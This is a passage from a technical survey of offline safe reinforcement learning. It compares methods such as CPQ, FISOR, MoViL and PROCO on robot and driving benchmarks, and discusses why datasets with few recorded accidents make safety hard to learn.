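CQL ranks first by estimated value, so someone using only that measure would have picked it. However, it ranks last by immediate reward, which ranged from −226% to +17% between seeds. Both measures could be right, since a policy may give up reward now to earn more later, but the large positive value estimate comes from a critic trained on limited data.

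A designer who cannot run trials can fix the settings in advance, based on similar tasks where testing was possible, and choose the value closer to imitation when in doubt. This gives up some reward, assumes that the tasks are similar, and makes sense only if the behaviour policy was acceptable.

### A familiar action can still be dangerous

None of these methods checks whether recorded actions are safe. Suppose operators took the earlier shortcut (reward 12, cost 6) in 5% of recorded runs and the detour (reward 9, cost 2) in the rest. Because the shortcut is in the data, its reward can be estimated without extrapolation. BCQ's ten proposals include it 40% of the time, and BEAR may allow the policy to take it every time. With τ = 0.9 and β = 1, IQL's weights raise its share from 5% to 51%. Each method works as designed but makes the policy more harmful than the operators were.

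More accurate reward estimates would not prevent this, because the formulas do not include the cost. BCQ's guarantee of doing at least as well as the behaviour policy likewise covers only reward.

Methods that keep a policy close to the data can also penalise actions that are safer than the recorded ones. If operators always braked at half strength, TD3+BC's imitation term penalises full braking as much as not braking at all. CQL likewise pushes down the critic's value estimate for an unrecorded emergency stop if that estimate is high. To distinguish safer unfamiliar actions from more dangerous ones, an algorithm needs information about harm as well as about how often each action occurs.

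## Methods for learning safe policies from a fixed dataset

The simplest way to add information about harm is to train a cost critic next to the reward critic and leave the rest of an offline method as it is. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this falls short. The combined method looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward under two conditions:

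average of Q_c(s, a) ≤ d and D(π, π_β) ≤ ξ

The first condition is the cost limit. The second keeps the policy π within a distance ξ of the behaviour policy π_β, as measured by D. BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian follow this pattern, adding a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to BCQ and BEAR.

The two conditions can conflict when the data mix safe and unsafe runs. Suppose half the recorded runs took the earlier shortcut (reward 12, cost 6), half took the detour (reward 9, cost 2), and the cost limit is 3. The policy can then take the shortcut in at most a quarter of runs. But if D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and ξ is 0.05, the policy has to take the shortcut in at least 34% of runs. That raises the average cost to at least 3.4, so no policy meets both conditions. Xu and colleagues saw a similar conflict in BEAR-Lagrangian,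 where the multipliers for the two conditions alternately increased and outweighed the reward.

Deleting the unsafe runs before training removes the conflict, but it also removes useful data. Suppose the drivers who took the shortcut first drove fast along an open road, where speed does no harm, while the cautious drivers drove slowly everywhere. The best safe policy drives fast on the open road and then takes the detour. No recorded run does both, so the algorithm has to join the start of an unsafe run to the end of a safe one, which researchers call *stitching*. It can't do this after the deletion, because only the unsafe runs included fast driving.

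### CPQ

Xu and colleagues' own method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), drops the distance condition. It treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe and then disregards the reward of every unsafe action.

**Step 1** raises the estimated cost of out-of-distribution actions. The cost critic minimises

(squared Bellman error of Q_c) − α × (average Q_c over out-of-distribution actions)

To find out-of-distribution actions, CPQ samples several actions from the current policy and passes them through the encoder of a variational autoencoder trained on the data. The encoder maps each action to a distribution over codes, and CPQ treats the action as out-of-distribution if this distribution is too far from the standard normal. The weight α grows until the average estimated cost of the out-of-distribution actions reaches 1.5 times the limit.

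**Step 2** removes unsafe actions from the reward update, whose target becomes

r + γ 1(Q_c(s', a') ≤ d) Q_r(s', a')

The indicator gives an unsafe next action a value of zero.

**Step 3** applies the same filter to the policy, which maximises the average of

1(Q_c(s, a) ≤ d) Q_r(s, a)

Suppose the cost limit is 5 and the robot can take the shortcut, the detour or full throttle. Full throttle does not appear in the dataset, and its estimated cost is 1 and its estimated reward is 20. A Lagrangian method would choose it at any penalty weight. Step 1 raises its estimated cost to about 7.5, which is over the limit. The filter then gives full throttle and the shortcut a value of zero, so the detour has the highest value, 9.

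Zero is a pessimistic value only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. If the robot lost a point for every step of delay, a value of zero could make an unsafe action look better than a safe one.

The filter also allows CPQ to do without a Lagrange multiplier. Step 1 distorts the cost critic, because raising some estimates also raises those for recorded actions near the edge of the data. Xu and colleagues found that the usual update, which maximises Q_r − λQ_c, worked badly with this critic. The filter is less sensitive to the distortion because it uses only whether an estimate is above or below the limit.

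An alternative is to reverse CQL's penalty, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues did for their safety critic, so that it raises the estimated cost of the actions the policy chooses. Xu and colleagues object that this also penalises the policy for choosing actions that are well represented in the data. Suppose the detour has a cost of 4.5 and the shortcut 5.5, each makes up half the data, and the policy has correctly learned to always take the detour. At α = 1, the earlier formula for that penalty raises the detour's estimate to 5.5 and lowers the shortcut's to 4.5. A filter with a limit of 5 would then block the safe detour and allow the unsafe shortcut. CPQ avoids this by penalising only the actions that its detector flags.

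Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough α raises the estimated cost of every out-of-distribution action above the limit. But the proof assumes that each of these actions has some small probability in the data, so it doesn't cover actions that are missing altogether. A second theorem states that the final policy's *estimated* cost is within the limit, but the true cost may still exceed it if the critic underestimates the cost of a recorded action.

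In tests on three simulated robots, half of the two million recorded steps came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. The cost was the torque at the robot's joints, which, unlike a rare accident, is present at every step. CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian while keeping the cost within the limit. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit because the detector wrongly flagged familiar actions.

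### The DSRL benchmark

CPQ did much worse on a broader set of tasks. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, which has since become the standard test for these methods. Of its 38 tasks, 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium, which builds on Safety Gym; eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, where balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots run or circle; and nine come from the driving simulator MetaDrive.

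Liu and colleagues gathered the data by training policies with several safe-learning algorithms under many cost limits and pooling the runs. They then thinned out runs with nearly the same total reward and cost, which left about 75,000 runs, ranging from reckless to cautious. A single careful operator's logs would cover a much narrower range of behavior, so good results on DSRL don't show that a method would work on such logs.

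DSRL reports *normalised cost* and *normalised reward*. Normalised cost is the average total cost of an episode divided by the cost limit, so a policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. With a limit of 10, a policy with a normalised cost of 0.5 still incurs an average cost of 5 per episode. Normalised reward is 0 for the lowest total reward on record for the task and 1 for the highest.

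CPQ's normalised cost was 12.5 in a task where a car has to press buttons among hazards. In the driving tasks its cost was almost zero, but its reward was negative. Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to errors in CPQ's cost estimates, which can be too low or too high. Errors in the recorded costs also matter. When the researchers relabelled some high-cost runs as low-cost and high-reward, CPQ's reward fell and its cost rose sharply in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

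### FISOR

One response is to learn which states are feasible instead of estimating total cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this in a method called FISOR, using the feasibility value V_h from the first section. V_h is zero or negative if some policy can still avoid every violation. A designer could also require zero expected cost, but a network's estimate is hardly ever exactly zero, so a small error would make a safe state look unsafe. V_h can be clearly negative in a safe state, so a small error is less likely to make that state look unsafe.

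To avoid searching over unrecorded actions, which makes the hazard look too small, FISOR reverses IQL's expectile regression, so that V_h(s) settles near the *lower* values of Q_h(s, a), by minimising

|τ − 1(u > 0)| u², where u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s)

FISOR's experiments use τ = 0.9, which gives a recorded action with a hazard below V_h(s) nine times the weight of one with a hazard above it.

This still mixes safe and unsafe actions. With the violation function that Keswani and colleagues adopted from FISOR, suppose half the recorded actions in a state are safe (Q_h = −1) and the other half lead into a hazard (Q_h = 25). The exact minimum is −1, so the state is feasible, but the expectile at τ = 0.9 is 1.6, so FISOR would class it as infeasible. About 74% of the recorded actions would have to be safe for the estimate to drop below zero, compared with 20% at τ = 0.99. Consistent with this,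 Zheng and colleagues found that a larger τ makes the policy bolder. These errors make FISOR cautious where the behaviour policy was often reckless, which is the safer direction in which to err.

Once the critics are trained, a diffusion model imitates the recorded actions with weights that depend on the state:

- In a feasible state, the weight is exp(α₁A_r(s, a)) if Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and zero otherwise.
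- In an infeasible state, the weight is exp(−α₂A_h(s, a)).

A_r is the action's extra reward compared with the state's value, and A_h is its extra hazard. The policy is therefore trained to maximise reward only among actions that look safe and, where a violation looks unavoidable, to minimise the violation. Removing the second objective raised the normalised cost in one navigation task from 0.83 to 4.00. When acting, FISOR samples 16 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard.

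In Zheng and colleagues' comparison of seven methods, only FISOR stayed within the cost limit on all 26 tasks. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later compared methods on all 38 DSRL tasks. FISOR exceeded the limit on five of the 12 tasks missing from the earlier comparison, and on two of those five its cost was about 12 times the limit.

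### MoViL

Wang and Zhang (November 2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to the discounting in FISOR's update because it can hide a violation far in the future. Their method, MoViL, has no discount and learns a sequence of sets, each for a longer period of safety.

The first set, K₀, contains every state without a violation. Each further set is

K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k)

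where Pre(K_k) contains the states from which some action is certain to lead into K_k. The set K_k therefore contains the states from which a policy can stay safe for at least k more steps.

Suppose a robot is three cells from a wall, moving toward it at three cells per step, and can reduce its speed by one each step. It has not crashed, so its state is in K₀. If it brakes, it moves two cells and is then one cell from the wall at speed two. That state is also in K₀, so the starting state is in K₁. But from there the robot hits the wall even if it brakes again, so the second state is not in K₁, and the starting state is therefore not in K₂.

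The sets can only shrink. Wang and Zhang state in their first theorem that the states remaining after infinitely many steps are exactly those from which a policy can stay safe forever, a set called the *viability kernel*. The theorem requires the sets of safe states and available actions to be closed, the actions to be bounded, and the dynamics to be continuous in a suitable sense.

With a fixed dataset, nobody can check every action, so MoViL turns each step into a yes-or-no question about recorded transitions. The label for a transition from s to s' is

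Y_k = (1 − z) b_{k−1}(s')

where z is 1 if the step caused a violation and b_{k−1}(s') is 1 if s' is in the previous set. A network learns the probability of a "yes" in each state, and MoViL keeps the state if this probability is at least p_min, which is 0.1 in the experiments. The labels are 0 or 1 however long the period, so the signal doesn't fade.

Wrongly removing a state does more damage than wrongly keeping one. A later round can still remove a state kept by mistake, but a removed state normally can't be restored, and its absence may cause the states before it to be removed too. MoViL therefore never removes a recorded state if at least k safe steps follow it in the data.

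The second theorem concerns the learned sets and requires deterministic transitions. Let C be a set of safe states in which the behaviour policy takes an action that stays safely inside C with probability at least α. Suppose the network underestimates the probability of a "yes" by at most ε₋ and overestimates it by at most ε₊. If

ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋

then every learned set contains all of C and no state outside the true K_k. The *minimum behaviour support* α is the heart of the theorem. If emergency braking is the only way out of some state and the recorded drivers braked there 30% of the time, the state can pass the threshold of 0.1. If they braked 5% of the time, MoViL may remove the state even though it is feasible.

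MoViL is cautious when the data provide too little support, but the condition on ε₊ is harder to trust. That condition must hold in every state of the previous set, including states far from the data, where no training examples prevent the network from predicting "yes" with high probability. The theorem therefore assumes the network is accurate even where missing data make its accuracy doubtful.

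The assumption of deterministic transitions also matters. If every action in some state causes a crash 80% of the time, the 20% of outcomes without a crash count as "yes", and the state passes the threshold. A recorded run that happened to pass through such a state without crashing would also prevent the state's removal.

MoViL adds a check on individual actions while the robot runs. Its basic policy imitates the top 20% by reward of the recorded runs whose total cost is at most 10. Two other networks each estimate the probability that the proposed action leads safely into the second-to-last learned set. If the lower estimate is below 0.99, MoViL compares ten similar actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, even if that action also fails the check.

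Wang and Zhang tested the learned sets on a Dubins car near a round obstacle. The Dubins car is a simple model of a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. They computed the viability kernel numerically on a fine grid and used it as the correct answer for checking the predictions of three methods at 60,000 states. Of the three, only FVI uses the car's equations of motion.

| Method | Overlap with the reference | Unsafe states classed as safe | Safe states classed as unsafe | Training time |
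|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.3% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 94.5% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 99.1% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

MoViL's boundary was the most accurate overall, but FISOR's errors were all cautious rather than dangerous, as the expectile example would suggest. The test also favoured methods that need behaviour support. The 200,000 recorded steps included many starts near the obstacle, and the steering was random or at full lock, so the data contained many crashes and last-moment escapes.

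### Changing one part of the method

Other methods keep much of this machinery but change how they represent the policy, the data or the limit.

*COptiDICE* (Lee and colleagues, 2022) is related to PDOCRL. It learns how often a good policy within the cost limit would visit each recorded state and action, and reweights the data accordingly. It has not been reliable in practice, exceeding the limit on 24 of 26 tasks in Zheng and colleagues' comparison.

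*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LSPC, which builds safety into the generative model. A variational autoencoder learns to imitate the data, with more weight on actions of low estimated cost, so that latent codes near zero produce actions that look safe. A second network then learns to pick codes that yield high reward within a narrow band around zero. Widening the band makes the policy less conservative. Koirala and colleagues bound how far the policy can exceed its cost limit, but at γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the bound is 20,000 times a measure of the distance between policies, so it is informative only if those policies are almost identical.

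*Budget-conditioned reachability*, from Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, allows some cost but keeps track of how much is left. The policy sees the remaining budget δ as part of the state and may take an action only if Q*_c(s, a), the lowest expected cost achievable after it, is at most δ. In a random world, simply subtracting each cost as it occurs can leave the robot stranded. Suppose an action costs nothing now and leads with equal probability to a state where the cheapest policy costs 0 or to one where it costs 8. Its lowest expected cost is 4, so a budget of 5 permits it. Subtraction leaves a budget of 5 either way, which is too little in the second state. Brahmanage and Kumar instead set the new budget to

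V*_c(s') + (δ − Q*_c(s, a))/γ

which is the least the new state can cost plus whatever was left over. Without discounting, this gives 1 or 9, and the average is still 5.

The method provably keeps the expected total cost within the limit, provided that some policy can meet that limit and the cost values are exact. In practice, it learns these values with a low expectile over recorded costs. If the estimates are noisy, the low expectile favours the ones that are too low.

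*QPT*, Hu and colleagues' method, trains a Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict actions from recent history and from a target reward and cost. Extra terms in the training objective favor actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost. When acting, QPT generates candidate actions for several targets, drops those whose estimated cost exceeds the cost target, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. A user can change the cost limit without retraining. However, QPT's Bellman target uses the lower of two cost critics' estimates, which makes it more likely to underestimate cost. Xu and colleagues deliberately avoided using the lower estimate in CPQ.

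*Latent feasibility guidance*, by Keswani and colleagues, introduces FOCAL, which keeps FISOR's division of states into feasible and infeasible but changes the policy update. FISOR's exponential weights magnify errors. With a temperature of 1, overestimating an action's advantage by 2 multiplies its weight by 7.4. FOCAL instead uses the gradient of the relevant critic and an imitation term, so the variance of its updates grows only in proportion to the variance of the critic's errors. It also varies its actions less as the estimated hazard approaches zero. In feasible states, however, the update has no hazard term, so only the imitation term keeps the policy from choosing unsafe actions in pursuit of reward. Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL met the cost limits on every task they tested.

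### Seven methods on 17 tasks

Wang and Zhang compared MoViL with six other methods on the Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive tasks, with a cost limit of 10. CDT is a Transformer policy like QPT but without the critics, and GSCO limits how far a generative policy can move from the data. The table gives normalised averages.

| Method | Tasks over the limit | Robot reward | Robot cost | Driving reward | Driving cost |
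|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 15 of 17 | 0.57 | 1.71 | 0.64 | 4.37 |
| CPQ | 4 of 17 | 0.33 | 3.10 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| CDT | 11 of 17 | 0.73 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| FISOR | 1 of 17 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| LSPC | 8 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| GSCO | 0 of 17 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| MoViL | 0 of 17 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

BCQ-Lagrangian, a naive combination of BCQ and a Lagrangian method, exceeded the cost limit on all nine driving tasks and six of the eight robot tasks. MoViL had the lowest average cost, and it earned more reward than FISOR and GSCO, the other two methods that kept costs low on every task.

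Some of MoViL's success comes from its choice of runs to imitate. On the robot tasks, the imitation policy without any safety check earned the highest reward of the variants tested, and its average cost came close to the limit. Adding the check on actions lowered the cost but also reduced the reward somewhat. The viability sets therefore account for only the last part of the improvement.

The results for the other methods depend heavily on who ran them. Hu and colleagues also used a limit of 10 and found that BCQ-Lagrangian stayed within it on all nine driving tasks. Koirala and colleagues report that the reward-seeking version of LSPC met the limit on all 28 of their tasks, while Brahmanage and Kumar found that LSPC exceeded it on seven of the nine driving tasks. For CPQ on the BallRun task, Wang and Zhang report a normalised cost of 13.67, while Hu and colleagues report 0.00.

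That 13.67 may not be a new measurement. Five of CPQ's rows in Wang and Zhang's table match Zheng and colleagues' table to the last digit, although the stated cost limits are 10 and 5 respectively, so the same normalised cost should mean twice the actual cost in Wang and Zhang's table. If the figures were reused, dividing by 10 instead of 5 would halve them and bring one of CPQ's four violations under the limit. This does not affect MoViL's own results, but it makes its margins over older methods uncertain.

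### What sixty episodes can show

Each result in Wang and Zhang's comparison is an average over three training runs with 20 test episodes each. That is enough to show that BCQ-Lagrangian's cost was nine times the limit on an easy driving task, but it gives much less information about rare failures. Even if a method incurred no cost in all 60 episodes, the 95% upper bound on its rate of episodes with any cost would be 4.9%. For a single trained policy with 20 episodes without cost, the bound would be 14%.

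Training can also go wrong by chance. If one in five training runs produced a dangerous policy, there would be a 51% chance that three runs produced no dangerous policies. A developer who then trained and deployed a fourth policy would still have a one-in-five chance of deploying a dangerous one.

An average cost near the limit is hard to interpret even with more episodes. In a button-pressing task, Brahmanage and Kumar's method averaged a normalised cost of 0.79, with a standard deviation of 2.10, over 20 episodes for each combination of three training runs and three cost limits. If that deviation describes 180 independent episodes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 1.10, so the true average could be over the limit. Episodes from the same trained policy are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

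The average also does not show how the cost is spread across episodes. At a limit of 10, a normalised cost of 0.05 over 60 episodes is a total cost of 30. This could be a cost of 1 in each of 30 episodes or a cost of 30 in a single episode, a difference that would matter to a hospital or a railway.

Choosing settings by their test results adds another bias. For each method and task, Hu and colleagues report the configuration with the highest reward among those whose measured cost was within the limit. This favours configurations whose measured cost was low by chance, much as a policy favours actions with underestimated costs. QPT met the limit on all 38 tasks, but on 13 of them its normalised cost was between 0.90 and 0.99. Some of these policies would probably exceed the limit in a fresh test.

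### When caution makes a policy useless

CPQ kept normalised cost within the limit on all nine driving tasks in Wang and Zhang's table, but its reward was negative on every one, below the lowest total on DSRL's scale. CPQ's filter is a likely cause. If the cost critic estimates that every action exceeds the limit, the filter gives every action a value of zero, and the policy has no reason to prefer driving forward to standing still. A stationary car may also look safer than it is, because the cost covers collisions and leaving the road but not the danger of blocking traffic.

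A policy can also have few safety violations because it fails at the task in other ways. Brahmanage and Kumar trained policies on about two years of recorded traffic to steer a ship through the Singapore Strait, and counted how often the ship came within 555 metres of another vessel. The rate was 30% for the recorded captains and 26% for Brahmanage and Kumar's policy, which reached its destination in 88% of runs. CCAC, another offline method, had a rate of 11%, but its ship never reached the destination and moved at nearly five times the captains' average speed. LSPC had a rate of 17% and reached the destination in 23% of runs.

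Imitating only the safe recorded runs sets a minimum standard for other methods, although how much reward is worth giving up for safety depends on the harm. This method needs no cost critic, and it met the limit on 37 of 38 tasks in Hu and colleagues' table. Its average reward on the driving tasks was 0.36, compared with −0.05 for CPQ, 0.49 for FISOR and 0.71 for QPT. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks it earned 0.58, compared with 0.42 for FISOR and 0.62 for QPT. Xu and colleagues warned against deleting the unsafe runs, and in these results doing so gave up a lot of reward in driving but very little on the Bullet-Safety-Gym robots.

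## Datasets that contain few or no accidents

All the methods in the DSRL comparisons learned from data with many violations. In their problem definition, Keswani and colleagues assume a dataset with both safe and unsafe runs. Operators of real machines try to avoid unsafe runs, and the fewer they have, the less a cost critic can learn about danger from their logs.

If the logs contain no accidents, every recorded cost is zero, and a cost critic that outputs zero everywhere fits them perfectly. Its Bellman target is always 0 + γ × 0 = 0, so more data of the same kind would not change its output. The Lagrange multiplier then shrinks to zero, and training optimizes the policy for reward alone.

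Feasibility methods have the same problem. In FISOR, every recorded state would have the same negative violation value, so every state would look feasible. In MoViL, every transition would get the label "yes", so no state would leave the learned set, and almost any action from the imitation policy would pass the check.

### What an operator's intervention removes

A log with no accidents can still contain infeasible states, from which no action by the agent can prevent an accident. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second, needs half a metre to brake, and records its state ten times per second. When it is 0.3 metres from the wall, the operator lifts it off the floor. The log shows no collision, but the last two states, at 0.4 and 0.3 metres, were already infeasible. Without the operator, the robot would have hit the wall at about 0.6 metres per second even under full braking.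 An algorithm that learns only from the recorded costs will not learn to avoid those two states, and will steer the robot through them if they lie on the quickest route to a goal.

Operator interventions change which kinds of accident appear in the data. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving with a trained operator at the wheel and 65,000 miles without one. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise. It counted 18 real contacts with other road users and 29 that happened only in these simulations.

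| Kind of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at crossings and turns | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

In all 14 real rear-end contacts, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car, which an operator can do little to prevent. Operators were much better at preventing angled collisions, so a critic trained only on the real contacts would have learned from one angled collision instead of 15. The other 14 were simulated, as were five of the eight most severe events.

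The simulations cover only a few seconds and rely on a model of how other drivers react, so Schwall and colleagues call them informative but not definitive. Operators take over for many reasons besides danger, and more than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no contact in simulation, so labelling every takeover as an accident would be a poor substitute for the simulations.

The time in which an operator can still prevent an accident may be very short. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), an expert takes over from a driving system when a collision threatens. Delaying the takeover by 0.3 seconds raised the rate of collisions with the road user who had triggered the takeover from 11.1% to 28.0%. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) allows for late takeovers by shifting the human's recorded correction earlier in steps of half a second, which gives the driving system examples of reacting sooner. These examples teach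 the system a better response, but they do not show what would have happened without one.

### PROCO

Xue and colleagues designed PROCO for datasets like these. It gives an existing offline method the knowledge of danger that the data lack. They tested it on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks after removing all but 100 unsafe samples per task, which they used to check one part of the method. They combined PROCO with FISOR, LSPC and CAPS, a method that learns several policies and switches between them to meet the cost limit. The table gives normalised averages, where a cost of 1 is the limit.

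| Method | Reward alone | Reward with PROCO | Cost alone | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks alone | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 0.14 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 0.11 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 0.19 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

Xue and colleagues describe these as safety improvements of more than 400%, which is the drop in cost as a percentage of the cost limit. Relative to each method's starting cost, the drop was 94% for FISOR, 86% for CAPS and 79% for LSPC.

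The loss of reward is large. With PROCO, FISOR was safe on 15 tasks, but its reward was below 0.1 on seven of them (0 is the lowest reward in the dataset). Some of these policies probably avoid hazards by making very little progress.

Plain imitation of the accident-free data had an average cost of 4.44 and exceeded the limit on every task. This is surprising because imitating only safe runs met the limit on 37 of 38 tasks in Hu and colleagues' comparison. The results probably differ because Xue and colleagues removed the violations but kept states from which a violation was hard or impossible to avoid. An imitator would then learn to approach the hazard without examples of the resulting violations. Hu and colleagues deleted whole unsafe runs, which also removed the approach to the hazard.

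### How PROCO supplies the missing accidents

PROCO first learns a dynamics model from the safe data. It trains seven networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keeps the five that predict best on held-out data.

Next, a language model writes a cost function as a short Python program. The model receives a description of the task, the sensor readings and the safety rule, with an instruction to make the function somewhat stricter than the rule. The program has to flag all 100 unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe data. If it fails, the language model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times.

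In one task, a robot is unsafe when it is within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar. The first program flagged only 2% of the safe data. The second increased the distances to 0.6 metres for hazards and 0.75 metres for pillars, and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 metres for hazards and 0.6 metres for pillars, and PROCO accepted it.

PROCO then simulates accidents. Starting from recorded states, the current policy picks actions with a little added noise, and the dynamics model predicts where they lead. A predicted state counts as unsafe if any of the five networks' predictions breaks the strict rule. PROCO keeps only the simulated runs that contain a violation, and applies the same rule to the recorded states. For a simulated step, the feasibility target is

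(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), highest V_h(s') among the five predictions}

so the most pessimistic network decides. The reward critic and the policy still learn only from recorded transitions, which keeps errors in the dynamics model out of the reward estimates.

In the main experiments each simulation lasts a single step, so PROCO can find violations only if the strict rule forbids states within one step of the recorded data. In the example with the wall, a rule that forbids coming within 0.45 metres turns the last two recorded states into violations. A robot at full speed then counts as unable to avoid a violation from 0.95 metres away, instead of 0.5. If the operator had always stepped in at 0.6 metres, the robot could get no closer than about 0.5 metres in one simulated step, and PROCO would find no violation.

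The requirement to flag at least 10% of the safe data prevents this by widening the forbidden zone until enough recorded states lie inside it. But the width then depends on how the operator behaved as well as on the hazard. PROCO would forbid a larger area if the data came from a very careful operator, who rarely went near the wall, than if it came from a careless one.

### Which parts matter

Xue and colleagues removed or changed one part of PROCO at a time, using the version built on FISOR.

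| Version | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| No simulated steps, only relabelled data | 0.19 | 1.27 | 7 of 17 |
| Simulated steps, but no relabelled data | 0.17 | 1.01 | 9 of 17 |
| No noise in the simulated actions | 0.14 | 0.86 | 10 of 17 |
| No instruction to be strict | 0.17 | 1.51 | 10 of 17 |
| No checking of the cost function | 0.15 | 1.45 | 8 of 17 |
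| Simulated data also used for reward and policy | 0.05 | 0.58 | 13 of 17 |

Each of these versions is far safer than FISOR alone, which has a cost of 10.70. Relabelling without any simulation achieves over 90% of the cost reduction. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having any rule for what counts as dangerous, which an accident-free dataset cannot supply. The remaining parts still matter, because they bring roughly half the tasks from just over the cost limit to within it.

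The average cost varied with the language model, from 0.60 with o4-mini and 0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.97 with DeepSeek R1. These are older models, so a current one might need fewer attempts. Xue and colleagues add that a human expert could write the cost function instead. Either way, the function can only use quantities that the robot observes, and PROCO doesn't work with camera images.

The method still needs some accident data, because the check uses 100 unsafe samples. A company with no recorded accidents could not run it, and a method that scores perfectly on 100 samples could still miss up to 3% of such cases.

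### Does the model stay accurate where there are no data?

PROCO's first guarantee is that the critic will identify every infeasible state. It assumes that each such state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, and that the ensemble's predictions include the true next state for every state and action. The second assumption has to hold even in situations missing from the data. Testing the networks on held-out safe data can't confirm this, because those data come from the same situations as the training data.

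Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption rarely holds, and prove a weaker result that allows for prediction errors. The estimated danger of an infeasible state can then be too low by an amount proportional to t × δ, where t is the number of steps to the violation and δ bounds the model's error at each step. If the violation is ten steps away instead of one, the error per step must be about a tenth as large to keep the same limit on the underestimate. This is the theoretical reason for the strict rule, which makes t smaller. But δ still has to bound the error in unrecorded situations, and nobody can measure that error without collecting more data.

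Longer simulations can raise the average cost sharply when the model is poor. With five simulated steps instead of one, it rose from 0.79 to 6.18 in the 12 navigation tasks, but only from 0.15 to 0.18 in the five tasks with speed limits, where the dynamics are easier to learn.

A third theorem makes no assumption about the model's accuracy. It states that, for any recorded state, adding PROCO either leaves the estimated danger at least as high as before or keeps it above zero, so the state still counts as infeasible. Xue and colleagues conclude that PROCO can't make a policy less safe by underestimating danger. However, the theorem only covers estimates at recorded states, and a policy's true cost can still rise. On the walking robot with a speed limit, adding PROCO raised the cost of LSPC from 0.00 to 2.08 and that of CAPS from 0.39 to 2.83. This was the only task on which CAPS had been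 safe without PROCO.

Some robots with cameras use a *world model*, a network that compresses images into a short code and predicts how the code will change. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden area. When the model was used to simulate the car driving in, it predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place. A safety critic trained on such predictions would learn that the area is harmless.

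One remedy is to treat a predicted step as a failure if the predictions of an ensemble of models differ too much. In a simple test, using 1,000 safe runs and no failures, this method separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 94%. But the forbidden area was also the area missing from the data, so the unfamiliar states were nearly the same as the dangerous ones.

Unfamiliar and unsafe states overlapped less in a harder task, where a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. The arm failed in 41% of attempts with no safety filter, 28% with a filter trained only on successful runs, and 20% with one also trained on recorded failures. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara, 2025) likewise trains a filter to avoid both unsafe and unfamiliar states.

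Disagreement among an ensemble's networks can't warn of an error they all share. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low everywhere, and the filters that relied on existing warning signals failed to prevent crashes. PROCO's five networks could share a mistake in the same way.

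Cao and Bansal compare each prediction with what the robot's camera shows a moment later, and make the safety filter more cautious as the error grows. Their method reduced failures, but it needs a robot that is already running, so it can't fill gaps in a dataset before deployment.

Caution also has a limit if the code leaves out important details. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe situation may have the same code, so a filter that must block the unsafe one has to block both. A separate encoder trained for safety reduced this overlap the most, but training it requires examples labelled as unsafe.

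### Fewer accidents or less data

Xue and colleagues also restored 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the unsafe data. Across three random selections of 10%, FISOR's average cost was between 6.75 and 7.05 alone and between 0.73 and 0.76 with PROCO. As the unsafe data increased, PROCO's reward hardly changed but its cost rose moderately, which they suggest was because the policy had begun to imitate some of the unsafe actions. The choice became a trade-off only when all the unsafe data was restored, with PROCO safer but earning less reward than FISOR alone.

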